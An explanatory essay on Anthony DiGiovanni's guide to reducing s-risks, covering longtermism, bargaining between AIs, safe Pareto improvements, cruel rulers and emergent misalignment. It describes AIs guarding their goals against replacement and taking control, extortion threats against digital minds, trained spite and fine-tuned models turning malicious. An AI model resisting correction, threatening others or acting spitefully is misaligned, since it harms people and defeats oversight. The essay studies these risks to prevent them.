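# Anthony DiGiovanni's "Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks"

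## What the guide is and why it gives priority to suffering risks

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* introduces the idea that the future could contain suffering on a cosmic scale, and that preventing this could be a top priority for people who want to do good. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, published it on 5 September 2023 and announced it as an updated introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. DiGiovanni first argues for the priority, then sorts the ways such suffering could arise, and finally surveys what people might do about them.

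DiGiovanni has a master's degree in statistics and came to CLR as a summer research fellow in 2020. According to an older version of CLR's *Team* page, he previously worked there on formal models of how AI agents could fail to cooperate. According to the current page, he now leads CLR's research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

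The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published the guide, began with volunteers in July 2013 and became an independent UK charity at the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* page. Its goal, as stated in *About us*, is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, and its main ethical concern is involuntary suffering. CLR's staff also believe that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, so CLR already accepts a good part of DiGiovanni's moral case.

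### What counts as an s-risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. DiGiovanni takes this definition from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who set it out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). "Significant" means significant relative to the amount of suffering we should expect in the future, counting only suffering that life originating on Earth could affect. This expected amount is the sum of the suffering in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability.

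This standard is demanding. If the future holds vastly more minds than the present, even a war that killed a billion people might not qualify as an s-risk. The standard concerns only size, so an extremely improbable event can still count, which matters a great deal for the argument.

S-risks overlap with existential risks but are not the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Althaus and Gloor object that this definition groups extinction with outcomes full of suffering. To show how s-risks differ from existential risks, they describe a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy beings would outnumber today's human population more than a million billion times over. But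 it would not be an existential catastrophe, since there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and civilization would have realized nearly all of its potential.

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, following Tobias Baumann's 2018 typology. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some goal. For example, settlers who love wild nature might seed many other planets with animals, and so spread predation and disease. In agential s-risks, somebody causes suffering on purpose, as a sadistic dictator with advanced technology might. Natural s-risks involve no agent's action. For instance, animals might suffer on distant planets with no one to help them.

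Reducing one type of s-risk can increase another. Humans who settle space could relieve the suffering of animals beyond Earth, but they would also have the resources to cause suffering themselves, accidentally or deliberately. DiGiovanni would therefore rather make future settlers more willing to help than make settlement more likely.

Nothing on this scale has ever happened. The nearest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming, which plausibly accounts for a large share of the suffering in Earth's history. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. This precedent supports the claim that new technology can multiply suffering even while human lives improve, but it provides little evidence about how likely suffering on a cosmic scale is.

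### Influencing the long-term future

The case for giving s-risks priority has three premises:

1. We should focus on influencing the long-term future, because most beings who matter morally may live then and we can predictably help them. This is longtermism.
2. Reducing intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility, and several credible moral views place it among the top longtermist priorities.
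3. The most effective way to reduce such suffering is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

Longtermism is most open to challenge on the claim that we can predictably improve the long-term future. The effects of small good deeds may compound over centuries, or unforeseen events may cancel or reverse them, and it may be impossible to tell which will happen. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers it with the idea of a persistent state, which is a state of the world that lasts for a very long time once entered. "Lock-in" means entering such a state.

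Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world will soon settle into one of two lasting political orders, and that the chance of an s-risk occurring is 2% under one and 1% under the other. Anyone who makes the safer order ten percentage points more likely cuts the overall risk by a tenth of a percentage point. They need to know which order is safer and whether their efforts favor it, but they don't need to forecast anything that happens after the world has settled. DiGiovanni concedes that this may be very hard to find out, and that the world might also drift gradually into a bad state with no single moment at which to intervene. He has since gone much further, arguing in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that we fail even to conceive of many relevant futures.

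Advanced AI is DiGiovanni's main candidate for a technology that could create a persistent state. An AI agent with final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, would judge every plan by the goals it has now. A plan that let engineers replace those goals would usually score badly, because the agent's successor would stop pursuing them. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its goals from change, both in itself and in later versions. Software can also be copied, and it does not age. If one such system became powerful enough to defeat rival AIs and keep humans from interfering, its goals could shape the use of resources for as long as it ran. Whether suffering resulted would depend on the goals it had when it took control, which its developers might influence beforehand.

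All this depends on AI systems turning out to be agents with stable final goals. The argument also depends on timing, since people alive today can shape the first superhuman AI only if it arrives in their lifetimes. DiGiovanni cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers whose median estimate was 2059 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He noted that answers varied a good deal with how the question was asked.

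That forecast is now out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from that April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave 2047. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The 2022 question also included physical work, so the two forecasts are not strictly comparable.

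Other forecasters expect it much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past. (One of these forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, was formerly CLR's lead researcher and still advises it.) The recent record favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all.

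Shorter timelines make DiGiovanni's case for urgency stronger than it was in 2023. They also leave less time to find out which persistent states are dangerous.

### How much suffering should count

A reader can accept longtermism and still think that the main task is to make sure there is a future at all. Such a reader disagrees with DiGiovanni partly about ethics. Several moral views would support a focus on s-risks, and we can distinguish them by what they imply about the future that Althaus and Gloor imagined, with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. We will assume that each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good.

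A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would consider this future overwhelmingly good. Someone who gives suffering lexical priority would reject it, because they believe no amount of other goods can justify a net increase in certain forms of suffering. Some versions of negative utilitarianism give suffering this priority.

A weighted priority is less absolute because it allows goods to make up for suffering, though only in much larger amounts. If one unit of suffering counts for as much as a million units of happiness, the imagined future is still easily good on balance, because its ratio of happiness to suffering is ten billion to one. Althaus and Gloor call this weight a "normative exchange rate" and conclude that preventing extinction is good by one's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. They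 report that some notable effective altruists put the expected ratio at a million to one, counting extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally weighty. They think that figure is far too high, though they also expect more happiness than suffering. Because there is no agreed unit for measuring happiness and suffering, DiGiovanni defines weighted views by comparison. Someone who would not accept an extra case of kidney stones for the sake of a thousand extra experiences of falling in love has more suffering-focused ethics than someone who would.

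The Asymmetry is the view that creating someone whose life contains more suffering than good is bad, while creating someone with a good life is at best neutral. On this view, the 10^35 happy beings in the imagined future are no reason to bring it about, and the 10^25 unhappy ones are a reason not to. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry doesn't have to give suffering priority over happiness among people who already exist.

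DiGiovanni also has an argument for readers who accept none of these views. It starts from moral uncertainty. If we do not know which ethical theory is right, it may be wise to choose actions that look good on many plausible theories, and nearly all of them condemn severe suffering, while they disagree about what makes a future positively good. I would not lean on this too heavily. – no

t because the theories differ over whether severe suffering is bad, but because they differ over what else is at stake. A classical utilitarian can agree that preventing 10^25 miserable lives would be excellent and still rank it far below securing 10^35 happy ones.

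Moral uncertainty can be a reason to prioritize preventing extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that we should keep humanity alive so that our descendants can reflect and discover what matters most, which extinction would make permanently impossible. Working on survival may look second-best by our current values, but the chance of finding and acting on better values later would more than make up for that.

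DiGiovanni replies that survival does not guarantee reflection. If people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard to coordinate on preventing suffering or any other moral aim. And if AI systems permanently disempower humans, they may cause s-risks too. In both cases, typical human values would no longer guide the future, much as if humans had gone extinct. This reply shows that s-risks can also destroy the option to reflect, but it does not settle the argument, because a person who cares mainly about that option would still want to know which danger is likelier and easier to reduce. Althaus and Gloor are more conciliatory. They accept that moral uncertainty gives even people who care strongly about suffering a reason to welcome some efforts to preserve the option, and they urge cooperation with those who work on survival.

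The guide also gives practical reasons to prioritize s-risks. Far fewer people work on them than on extinction risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. Preventing a massive increase in suffering is also a simpler goal, and perhaps an easier one, than achieving a flourishing future, which requires many things to go right together. However, DiGiovanni cautions that s-risks may be less neglected than they look, because people with other motives may already be doing the most useful work, for example by reducing political polarization.

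### Worst cases and their probability

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to focus on s-risks, the worst cases of future suffering, rather than on abolishing familiar kinds such as disease and poverty. First, future people will probably be willing and able to end many familiar kinds without our help, as long-run improvements in health suggest. Second, the universe, as far as we can tell, contains little suffering compared with what a spacefaring civilization could create, so there is much more room for things to get worse than to get better. He also assumes that much of the expected suffering comes from a fairly small set of factors that people today can influence, since otherwise there would be no particular events to prevent.

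Whether s-risks deserve priority depends on their probability as well as their size. In an invented example, a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering and a worst-case future contains 1,000. If the worst case has a probability of 1%, turning it into a typical future prevents about 10 units in expectation (1% of 999), while ending all suffering in typical futures prevents about 1. If the probability is 0.05%, averting the worst case prevents only about 0.5 units, so ending ordinary suffering prevents more. The break-even point is 0.1%, assuming that both projects cost the same and are equally likely to succeed.

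The case for giving s-risks priority therefore depends heavily on how probable they are. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits the value of preventing them for anyone who expects a long future to be very good. He also acknowledges that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable, since there is no direct evidence for them and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future toward goals other than suffering. But he points out that technological trends could give powerful agents both access to space and the means to cause enormous suffering whenever it served their purposes.

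Althaus and Gloor are more confident. They point out that many different scenarios could lead to astronomical suffering, and that the chance of at least one happening may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument still needs evidence about how likely each scenario is. Ten independent scenarios at 1% each give a combined chance of nearly 10%, but ten at 0.005% each give only 0.05%, which is on the losing side of the example above.

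However improbable an s-risk is, imagining a large enough catastrophe would make the calculation favor giving it priority. If the worst case contains a million units of suffering, the break-even probability falls to one in a million. Some decision theorists consider it irrational to let tiny chances of enormous harms dominate a decision, and DiGiovanni does not try to refute them. He says only that s-risks may not be improbable enough for the objection to apply.

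Many people in AI research regard alignment, making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, as the central problem. DiGiovanni argues that solving it is not necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, because it may be enough to steer a system away from the particular preferences and decisions that lead to massive suffering, even if the system remains misaligned in other ways. DiGiovanni also argues that solving alignment is not sufficient, because the people who control an aligned AI might be cruel or indifferent to the suffering their projects cause.

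## Conflict and threats between AI systems

An AI system may cause suffering on purpose even if it places no value on suffering. Suppose that one AI, A, cares about a large colony of digital minds, which run on computer hardware and might be able to suffer. Another AI, B, wants some of A's resources. B doesn't care about the colony, but it can use A's concern to make a threat. If B convinces A that it will torment the colony unless A hands over the resources, A may well comply, and then nobody suffers. But to be convincing, B may have to bind itself in advance to carry out the threat, and then it will torment the colony if A refuses. DiGiovanni classes this as an agential s-risk, along with harm by an AI that has come to value cruelty for its own sake.

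The pathway requires at least two AIs that can hurt each other. A single AI that had defeated all its rivals, like the one in DiGiovanni's argument about lock-in, would have no one on Earth to bargain with. The pathway also requires bargaining to fail, which is puzzling because both sides lose when it does.

### Why rational parties fight

In a 1995 article that DiGiovanni cites, the political scientist James Fearon asked why humans fight wars when a deal could leave both sides better off. Suppose A and B contest 100 units of a resource. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units, because a deal avoids the combined loss of 20 units.

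One answer is private information. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. A strong A expects 70 from war and will reject anything less, while a weak A expects only 30. B can guarantee peace by offering 70, which leaves B with 30. If B offers 30 instead, a weak A accepts, leaving B with 70, but a strong A fights, leaving B with an expected 10. The low offer therefore gives B an average of 40, so B makes it and accepts a 50% risk of war. A strong A would announce its strength, but a weak A would make the same claim, so B has no reason to believe it.

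Two sides may fight even with full information. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning a war is 60% today and will be 90% next year. A can now promise B 40 units, but next year A could expect 80 from a war and would demand at least that much, leaving B at most 20. B expects 30 from fighting today, so it fights unless A can bind itself to keep the promise.

A credible commitment, meaning a binding promise or threat that others can verify, would solve this last problem, and AIs may be better at making them than governments are. An AI could hand a negotiation to a subagent whose instructions the other side can audit. But the same ability creates a new danger, which DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) illustrates with two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each has a reason to commit first, because its rival must then choose between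 accepting 40% and fighting. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done, leaving their successors unable to reach a deal.

Each AI could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni explains that this might not help, because a rival that knows an AI will back down can exploit it by demanding more. The AI may therefore prefer to make its commitment unconditional.

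DiGiovanni acknowledges that Fearon's explanations apply to AIs only to the extent that AIs behave like the rational actors of game theory. The explanations show that greater intelligence would not by itself rule out war, but they can't be used to estimate how often war would happen, let alone how often it would involve suffering on the scale of an s-risk.

### Making agreement easier

DiGiovanni recommends research on cooperation between AIs as an arguably more robust way to reduce s-risks than work on alignment. Some of this research concerns bargaining when the parties disagree about fairness. In the example with 100 units, A and B must still choose a split that gives A between 50 and 70, and reasonable principles lead to different choices. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, which gives A 60 and B 40. An equal split gives each 50.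 If A insists on 60 and B on 50, their demands total 110, and they may fight even though both demands are defensible. DiGiovanni wants bargaining mechanisms that avoid such breakdowns and that AIs would have incentives to adopt. Developers could also train their AIs to compatible standards, which is one reason to want coordination between AI laboratories.

Disclosing information addresses the problem of bluffing. If a strong A could prove its strength, B would offer 70 and there would be no war. A weak A could no longer pass for strong, because B would treat a lack of proof as a sign of weakness. An AI might open its code to inspection, which no army could do. But what A reveals might also help B attack it, so A might disclose only if B has bound itself not to take advantage.

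Programs that base their choices on each other's code can make cooperation rational where it otherwise would not be. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two ordinary players end up with 1 each. Now suppose each player instead submits a computer program that can read the other's code. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. A single stray character would end this cooperation, so researchers have looked for versions that tolerate differences in code. But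 even those versions do not settle how to divide 100 units, because suitable programs could support many different divisions.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds requires no contact between agents. It relies on the idea that if two agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. Suppose that in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will choose whatever A chooses. If A cooperates, it can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If A defects, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. "Large worlds" refers to a universe, or many universes, big enough to contain similar reasoners far beyond our reach. An agent that accepted the argument might avoid causing suffering that those distant agents would object to, expecting them to show similar restraint.

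Many decision theorists would reject this calculation because A's choice does not cause B's. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so it recommends defecting however strongly the two choices are correlated. Evidential cooperation therefore depends on which decision theory advanced AIs follow and how similarly AIs with different training reason.

### Safe Pareto improvements

These remedies are all meant to help the parties agree or cooperate. Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the changes to bargaining that DiGiovanni now researches, instead limit the damage when the parties fail to agree. They are meant to benefit everyone, whatever strategies the parties started with.

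In the formal definition, each party acts through a program, which is a conditional commitment such as "demand 60%, and fight if they refuse". Let *p* be the list of all the parties' programs and *P* the set of lists that might arise. An SPI is a transformation *f* that turns each list *p* into a new list *f*(*p*) such that, for every *p* in *P*, each party's payoff under *f*(*p*) is at least as high as under *p*. The improvement is safe because this holds for every *p* in *P*, so the parties don't have to predict how the bargaining would have gone or agree on a fair split.

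A surrogate goal is an added goal that draws threats away from what an agent originally cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) report *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, it is the best-known kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), and Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed the broader theory of SPIs.

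Suppose B demands 30 units from A and threatens to torment A's colony of digital minds if A refuses. The torment would be as bad for A as losing 50 units, and B would lose 10 units by inflicting it. A gives in to such threats 80% of the time.

Before B makes any threat, A builds a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as the broadcast of a certain pattern of radio noise. A designs the successor to give in to threats of this broadcast 80% of the time as well, and lets B verify the design. B would lose only 9 by broadcasting the noise, so it now does slightly better by threatening to broadcast it.

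| | B threatens the colony | B threatens the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A's side pays 30 | 80% | 80% |
| Cost to B of acting on the threat | 10 | 9 |
| Harm to A's original goal if B acts | 50 | 0 |
| B's expected result | 24 − 2 = 22 | 24 − 1.8 = 22.2 |
| A's expected result, by its original goal | −24 − 10 = −34 | −24 |

B gains a little, and A gains a lot because the chance that B torments the colony falls from 20% to zero while A's expected payment to B stays the same. This protects A only from the worst consequences of refusing, and B can still extort it.

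The result depends on the successor taking the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it gave in to threats to make the broadcast only 60% of the time, B could expect 18 − 3.6 = 14.4 from making them and would go back to threatening the colony. If it gave in more often than before, B would have reason to make more threats. DiGiovanni notes that A does not need to change its preferences broadly, because a policy of responding to both kinds of threat the same way would be enough.

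Renegotiation is another kind of SPI. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over whose values to give a successor. A is programmed to demand a 50% share no matter what, and B is programmed to demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

Now suppose each AI adds a clause to its program. If the other program lacks this clause, the AI acts as before. If the other program has it, the AI makes the same demand as before, but when the demands clash it proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. They follow the proposal if both have made it. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they still fight, but neither sets off a doomsday device.

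A takeover attempt could also be terrible. In a more ambitious safe Pareto improvement (SPI), the parties would simulate a war and honor the result. In the original example with 100 units, A would get 60 and B would get 40 on average, and each would avoid losing 10 units in a real war. DiGiovanni cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as one historical precedent for SPIs, though he acknowledges important differences.

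Both examples assume that the parties can verify each other's programs or goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies SPIs that rely on promises whose violation the other players can detect by watching what happens. One such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. This may be easier to arrange than inspecting an AI's reasoning, but if the observers learn of a violation only afterward, there must also be a penalty for breaking the promise.

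### Would each side agree to one?

An SPI makes everyone at least as well off as their original programs would. But a party may still not want to take part, because the prospect of an SPI may change which programs the parties choose. If B knows that a clash will no longer end in doomsday, it may demand 90% instead of 80%. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks. A may foresee B's higher demand and refuse to join.

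DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure A. Participation independence requires B to make the same demand it would have made if A had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires B to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. Suppose B expects A to take part and demands 60%, and would still demand 60% if A unexpectedly did not. If B would have demanded only 50% had it known A would not take part, it meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

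In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, each party individually prefers to use the same SPI, which leaves no party worse off than if it had given in completely to the others. Suppose the only possible deals are 60 units for A and 40 for B, or the reverse, and a fight would leave each side with 10. If each insists on the deal that favors it, the SPI still guarantees each side at least 40. A can safely offer B a fallback worth 40 because B could have had 40 anyway by giving in, so B gains nothing by provoking a clash.

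The proof rests on three assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better:

- **Timing.** The parties choose their commitments independently, so none can move first to influence the others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without this assumption, but he has not yet checked it precisely.
- **Beliefs.** No party expects those who refuse the SPI to punish those who use it by bargaining harder. The rationale is that harder bargaining would disqualify them from the fallback. But a wary party might set its demands by a crude rule, such as "demand more from anyone who uses SPIs", and then the rationale fails.
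- **Verification.** Each party can check precisely what the other would have done in response to different commitments. Otherwise, A cannot tell whether B is exploiting its offer.

The verification assumption seems especially demanding because it concerns choices that are never made. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem, since B would only have to verify that A had changed its successor's goals and handed over the bargaining. But they may work only if A adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal stands to lose something if B carries out a threat, so it has a reason not to demand too much.

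Oesterheld has identified another gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. Proving that an SPI beats the default does not prove that it beats every other alternative. In the colony example, A's surrogate goal improves its expected result from −34 to −24. But suppose A could instead build a successor that never pays, and prove this to B before B committed itself to any threat. B might then leave A alone, and A would lose nothing. If B had already committed itself, however, the colony would suffer. The 2024 paper tries to address this gap with a transformation that works for any set of programs, so a party that prefers a stubborn program can keep it and add the fallback.

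### Early commitments and tests of current models

In an agenda CLR published in April 2026, DiGiovanni concedes that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs by default. If so, work on SPIs matters mainly when something would otherwise prevent their use. DiGiovanni worries mainly that early AIs, or the people supervising them, will rule SPIs out by mistake. They might make crude, irreversible commitments before considering an SPI, or undermine other parties' incentives to accept one.

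Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then wipes out humanity. Nobody would be left to approve the change. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a misaligned AI could misuse it.

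Very few people work on these questions. In its *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*, an online course held in August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) put the total at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers. CLR wrote in its *Summer Update 2026* that its limited capacity was holding back progress.

Part of the agenda is to test whether current AI models make the mistakes that DiGiovanni fears. Some tests would look at behavior, such as whether a model recommends a commitment that rules out SPIs or fails to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable. For example, a tester might ask a model to draft an irrevocable demand for 60% of a shared resource and see whether it suggests leaving room to renegotiate. Other tests would look at whether a model understands what an SPI is, reasons well about other parties' incentives, is overconfident on disputed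 points, and investigates its options before a high-stakes decision. DiGiovanni plans to start with multi-turn conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through subagents, and finally use richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) introduces a guide to carrying out this plan, covering the initial workflow, the next steps and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The post is only a few sentences long and doesn't name any models or report any results. The closest thing to a finding is an informal remark in the April agenda that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they helped with some tasks. This is weak evidence about the AIs that might one day fight over cosmic resources, and DiGiovanni says it is unclear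 how well results from today's models will carry over.

He also expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. He still wants to focus on those and leave models' general bargaining habits alone, because broader interventions could backfire. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of AIs that become so wary of commitments that they delay the ones that would support an SPI.

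## Cruelty, training errors and neglect

An AI that torments a rival's digital minds to win a negotiation uses their suffering only as a means. DiGiovanni's other agential s-risks involve people or AIs that want others to suffer, whether out of cruelty, from a wish to punish, or because their training went wrong. Incidental and natural s-risks require only that powerful agents don't care enough to prevent suffering.

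### Cruel rulers

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that cruel people could do lasting harm if they controlled advanced technology. They mean people with high levels of the Dark Tetrad, four traits that psychologists study together. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, lack of guilt, boldness and impulsiveness. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

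The argument depends on these traits tending to occur together. Sadism gives someone a reason to cause suffering, while Machiavellianism and narcissism often bring an obsession with power. Because the traits are correlated, sadists may be overrepresented among people who seek power. A willingness to betray and murder could also help them get it, particularly in a politically unstable country.

Althaus and Baumann's main examples of cruel leaders are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. All three died, which limited what they could do. If Stalin had had an AI that did whatever he wanted and a way to upload his mind to a computer, he might have ruled forever, with nobody left to restrain him. A cruel leader could also do damage without ruling the world, for example by ignoring warning signs in an AI project.

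The psychological evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that narcissism is clearly associated with becoming a leader. The evidence on psychopathy is mixed. One meta-analysis linked it to the number of leadership positions people had held, but not to their peers' ratings of them as informal leaders. The review *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* points out that most research on these traits at work consists of one-off surveys in which people describe themselves. Such surveys can't show whether ruthlessness helps people gain power or results from having it.

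They may also miss the most dangerous people. A standard checklist for psychopathy measures two groups of traits. The first includes cruelty, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt, and the second includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann are most afraid of people who score high on the first group and low on the second, because they have the self-control to stay out of prison and hide their intentions. Such people can easily lie on a questionnaire.

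Showing that personality caused the great atrocities is even harder. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look for cruelty in leaders who did enormous harm and overlook it in others. They also accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered more than leaders' personalities. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, such ideologies were a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though many of the judgments behind that count are debatable. Althaus and Baumann reply that malevolent people are drawn to violent ideologies and can make them worse, and that far more people already work against extremism.

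Even a cruel and immortal dictator might not cause an s-risk. Three of the four traits could leave a secure ruler merely indifferent to others. A sadist who enjoys watching his victims may not want billions more whom he will never see. To cause suffering on a cosmic scale, he would need a motive beyond his own enjoyment.

### The wish to punish

Retribution could provide such a reason, because someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer may want all of them to suffer, whether or not he is there to watch. DiGiovanni points out that few people want to increase suffering indiscriminately, but many feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. Hostility to outsiders can strengthen this feeling. He expects the feeling to persist unless people argue against it, because it appears throughout history.

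*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. The analysis covers the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. Some of them gave three consistent answers. They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% gave all three answers. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

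I would not read these figures as the share of people who would build a hell if they could, because the samples came from the internet, the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the participants, and it is easy to endorse an abstract punishment. But the wish was only modestly correlated with sadism (0.25), so it is probably not confined to people with cruel personalities. Fanatics who acted on it could cause astronomical suffering even if they permanently controlled only 1% of the reachable universe.

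### How an AI could come to want harm

An AI might come to value suffering even if nobody intended it to. For example, training might select for spite, a willingness to accept a loss to harm others. Suppose developers make two AIs compete and keep whichever scores higher. An AI that gives up 1 point to make its rival lose 3 moves 2 points ahead, so the developers keep it. DiGiovanni compares this to the evolution of malevolent traits in humans, which presumably helped some of our ancestors.

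Spite might also arise from training on constant-sum games, in which the players' scores always add up to the same total. If the total is 10, an AI that scores 7 leaves its opponent with 3. An AI that wants a high score will therefore play the same way as one that wants its opponent to have a low score, and developers can't tell from the games which kind of AI they have trained. The two behave differently only when harming the other side no longer helps. If each could choose between 5 points for both players and 4 for itself with 0 for its opponent, the first AI would choose 5 each and the second would choose 4 and 0.

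Nobody yet knows whether real models generalize in this way. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had investigated whether training models on constant-sum games with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, makes them spiteful. They had not yet published the work, and it isn't among the publications CLR listed for the first half of 2026.

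An AI could also pick up a desire for revenge by imitating human writing. DiGiovanni's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose vengeful behavior made the news in February 2023. Training doesn't have to reward cruelty for this to happen, because the AI may learn to play a vengeful character.

A near miss is a failed attempt at alignment that produces an AI whose goals involve suffering but that acts to increase it. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to cause suffering unless doing so helps it make them. But an AI that developers train to reduce suffering has to treat suffering as important, and a small mistake could make it increase suffering instead.

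Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2019, though with little at stake. Researchers wanted a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to write the worst-rated text it could. People can easily notice such a failure and retrain the model. A dangerous near miss would have to go unnoticed until the AI was too powerful to correct, which might happen with a subtler error. For example, an AI with a mistaken concept of happiness might count miserable minds as happy and create as many of them as possible.

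### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, experiments have shown that teaching a model one kind of bad behavior can make it malicious in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues, working with CLR, further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

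The experimenters also tried a version in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment, which suggests that the model responded to the apparent bad intent behind the code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) later found that a newer model, GPT-4.1, did become misaligned after this training when test questions contained cues from the training.

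The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, created questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

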